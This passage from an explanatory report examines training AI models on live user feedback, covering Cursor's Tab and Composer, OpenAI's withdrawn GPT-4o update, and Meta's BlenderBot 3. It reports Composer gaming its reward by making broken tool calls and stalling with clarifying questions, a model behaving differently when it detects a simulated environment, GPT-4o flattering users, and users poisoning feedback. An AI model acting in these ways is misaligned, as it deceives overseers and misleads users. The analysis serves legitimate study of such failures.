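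It is unclear how soon this would matter for an operator who makes a few hundred small updates to a model with billions of weights. Kongsilp's run with true outcomes showed no sign of it after 365 nights, but the model never had to learn a new kind of task, so this was a weak test. An operator can check directly by periodically training both the current checkpoint and the original model on the same new task and comparing how quickly they learn.

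Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital podcast, 2026). He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

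Dohare and colleagues showed that continual backpropagation keeps a network able to learn, but not that it prevents forgetting. In their test with a growing number of image categories, they kept training on the old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. The method resets little-used units, which might even erase an ability that recent users haven't needed, unless the algorithm can tell useless units from rarely useful ones.

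## What companies that train on live users have reported

Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have each described training a model on feedback from real users. Their models were far larger than the ones in Kongsilp's simulations, and each update used far more data. But the companies chose what to publish, so their reports omit any faults they didn't notice or preferred not to discuss.

### Cursor's Tab model

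Cursor's first live loop trained Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor wanted to stop distracting people with bad suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter, a small model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor changed the Tab model itself instead. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

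$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of any further suggestions that could follow it.

To keep the data on-policy, Cursor repeatedly released a new checkpoint, collected users' reactions to it and trained again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model. The new one would make 790 suggestions in the same time, and they would accept about 303. On these figures, most of the gain came from showing 30% fewer suggestions that programmers didn't accept.

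Even with a signal this simple, developers must decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of the loop in which the software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A user who spends more than ten seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it.

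### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, gets most of its training in simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code and then ran RL in simulated Cursor sessions. The simulation is never perfect, and Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

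The live loop avoids that problem by training on real sessions. Each five-hour round adjusts all the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy even with nearly on-policy data, and they needed large batches to make progress.

Before each release, Cursor checks for regressions with tests that include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter and vaguer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also mentions separate tests of other behaviour, such as how the model handles ambiguous requests. These tests suit a coding product, but a benchmark drawn from one company's engineers could miss regressions that affect customers who do different kinds of work.

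Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't give the number of users or a margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

The companies give more detail about two faults. Composer works by calling tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. In RL, a discarded example can't make any behaviour less likely. Composer was penalised for failing hard tasks but not for making broken calls, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. The rule for discarding examples had caused the error, although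 discarding failures would have been safe in SFT.

The other fault came from a reward that depended partly on Composer's edits. Bad edits could lower the reward but questions couldn't, so Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Questions are often the right response to a vague request, but this reward never gave the model an incentive to go back to editing. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but a suggestion with a good chance of acceptance has a positive expected reward.

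The share of edits that users keep would not have revealed this fault, and might have risen because of it. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits, or 80%. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 of 80, so the rate rises to 90% while the model does less useful work. An operator also needs to track the number of edits.

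Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live loop than in a simulation, because real users who are trying to get something done will object. This works for failures that users can see, but a polite clarifying question gives them little to object to, and Cursor caught that problem through its monitoring. Users can also miss bad code at first. In *Continual Learning*, a talk for a company that sells tools for this kind of training, Karanam said that people tend to accept whatever a coding agent writes and discover five commits later that it broke everything. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which may be too soon to catch such failures. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

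Cursor has since expanded both its simulated training and its use of logs. In May 2026, it reported training Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In July, Cursor announced Grok 4.5, a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how users interacted with code and tools. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product is now called Grok Build.

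### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Jackson and colleagues also reason that if the reward accurately reflects what users want, raising it must improve the model. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how much this argument depends on that condition. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

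OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that RL for these models combines many rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

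An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward for user approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6 + 0.3\,w > 0.8 - 0.2\,w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.4$$

Two changes that each give approval a weight of 0.25 would pass if tested separately. Together they raise the weight to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery.

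The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and released the update.

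The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have not improved. The airline's judge has the same weakness when it approves more conversations as false booking reports become more common.

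OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster, but OpenAI still judged it necessary to replace the weights.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Willison (2025) criticised that explanation as "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's second one, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. There, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results looked good.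 It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs reward, if OpenAI did this. The company says the thumbs signal likely amplified sycophancy and thinks memory made it worse in some cases, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. A reward for long-term satisfaction would also have drawbacks. It would arrive late, when a newer model may have replaced the one that wrote the answers, and many other things affect whether someone is still satisfied a month later.

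### BlenderBot 3 and users who mislead on purpose

Meta's older experiment gives more detail on the quality of user feedback because the company released much of the data. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a plan to keep improving the chatbot using those conversations, in successive large batches rather than during the chats.

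Users could like or dislike each message and give a reason for a dislike. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample of the bot's replies, with these results:

| User's reaction | Replies that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---:|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked: other reason | 70.5% |
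| Disliked: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked: off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers rated about 49% of the disliked replies good, when the four kinds of dislike are weighted by how often users chose them. The users may still have been right about some of these, since they knew what they had wanted. But training on every disliked reply as a bad example would have penalised many replies that other people found acceptable.

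Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones. It was 80.7% accurate when trained on about 94,000 user reactions and 88.8% accurate when trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments. Adding the user reactions to the crowdworker judgments, after removing the least reliable users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The researchers then used classifiers to label the whole log and trained a smaller BlenderBot, with 3 billion weights, to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones.

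| Training of the smaller model | Replies the classifier approved | Word overlap with expert replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' likes and dislikes used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Classifier's labels | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| Classifier's labels, second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The first column overstates the progress, because the same classifier chose the training examples for the last two rows. Overlap with expert-written replies, a crude but more independent measure, improved only slightly. The evidence is better for the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

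Training on the classifier's labels also reduced the smaller model's share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations, from 64.2% to 59.8%. A test of ordinary conversation would have missed this. Xu and colleagues taught the model one fixed sentence for changing the subject, which made it safe, but it used the sentence far too often and the classifier's approval fell to 39.7%. Varying the sentence and adding harmless conversations where the model shouldn't use it restored approval to 90.4%, with at least 99.6% of replies safe.

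Xu and colleagues also retrained the separate program that blocks unsafe messages. Its score on the bot's real conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. Its performance on three older public tests was unaffected, but on a fourth, made up of deliberately tricky messages, its score fell from 86.2 to 78.7, although they describe performance on the older tests as unaffected. The retraining data still included the older examples, so replay did not fully protect the program's ability to handle tricky messages.

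Some BlenderBot users also tried to make the model worse. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to detect them in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case*. As in confident learning, the methods compared each label with the prediction of a model that hadn't trained on it. An example-level filter drops the labels that disagree with the prediction. A user-level filter drops everything from anyone whose labels disagree too often, assuming that people who mislead once will do it again.

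They tested the filters on a small set of messages labelled safe or unsafe, where half the simulated users gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%. The example filter cut this to 19%, and combining the two filters cut it to 12%, not far from the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of which users were misleading. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot's users, taking a user's other messages into account also improved detection of bad messages, but this test did not look for false labels.

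The filters failed against users who submitted only disguised unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. Without a filter, the error rate was 21%. None of the six methods lowered it, and five raised it to between 28% and 38%. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so it gave the model no basis for predicting anything other than the false labels. A filter of this type could also mistake an honest expert for a saboteur, because someone who keeps correcting a model's errors also disagrees with it often. Ju and colleagues did not study whether such errors grow over repeated rounds.

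### How many rounds each model went through

At five hours a round, Cursor could complete fourteen rounds in about three days, as many as in Kongsilp's two-week runs. Over a year, it could release about 1,750 checkpoints. If some untested ability fell by 0.01 percentage points each round, the total loss would be 17.5 points.

The published cases may never have run long enough for damage from live training to accumulate. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, so it did not inherit any damage that live training had done to the weights of earlier Composers. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, and it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on the original training sets together with the new conversations. These practices resemble retraining from an early checkpoint more than a long chain of updates.

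Large batches also make first-night collapses like those in Kongsilp's simulations unlikely. But they don't help against recurring errors, such as broken tool calls that are never penalized or flattering answers that users reliably like.
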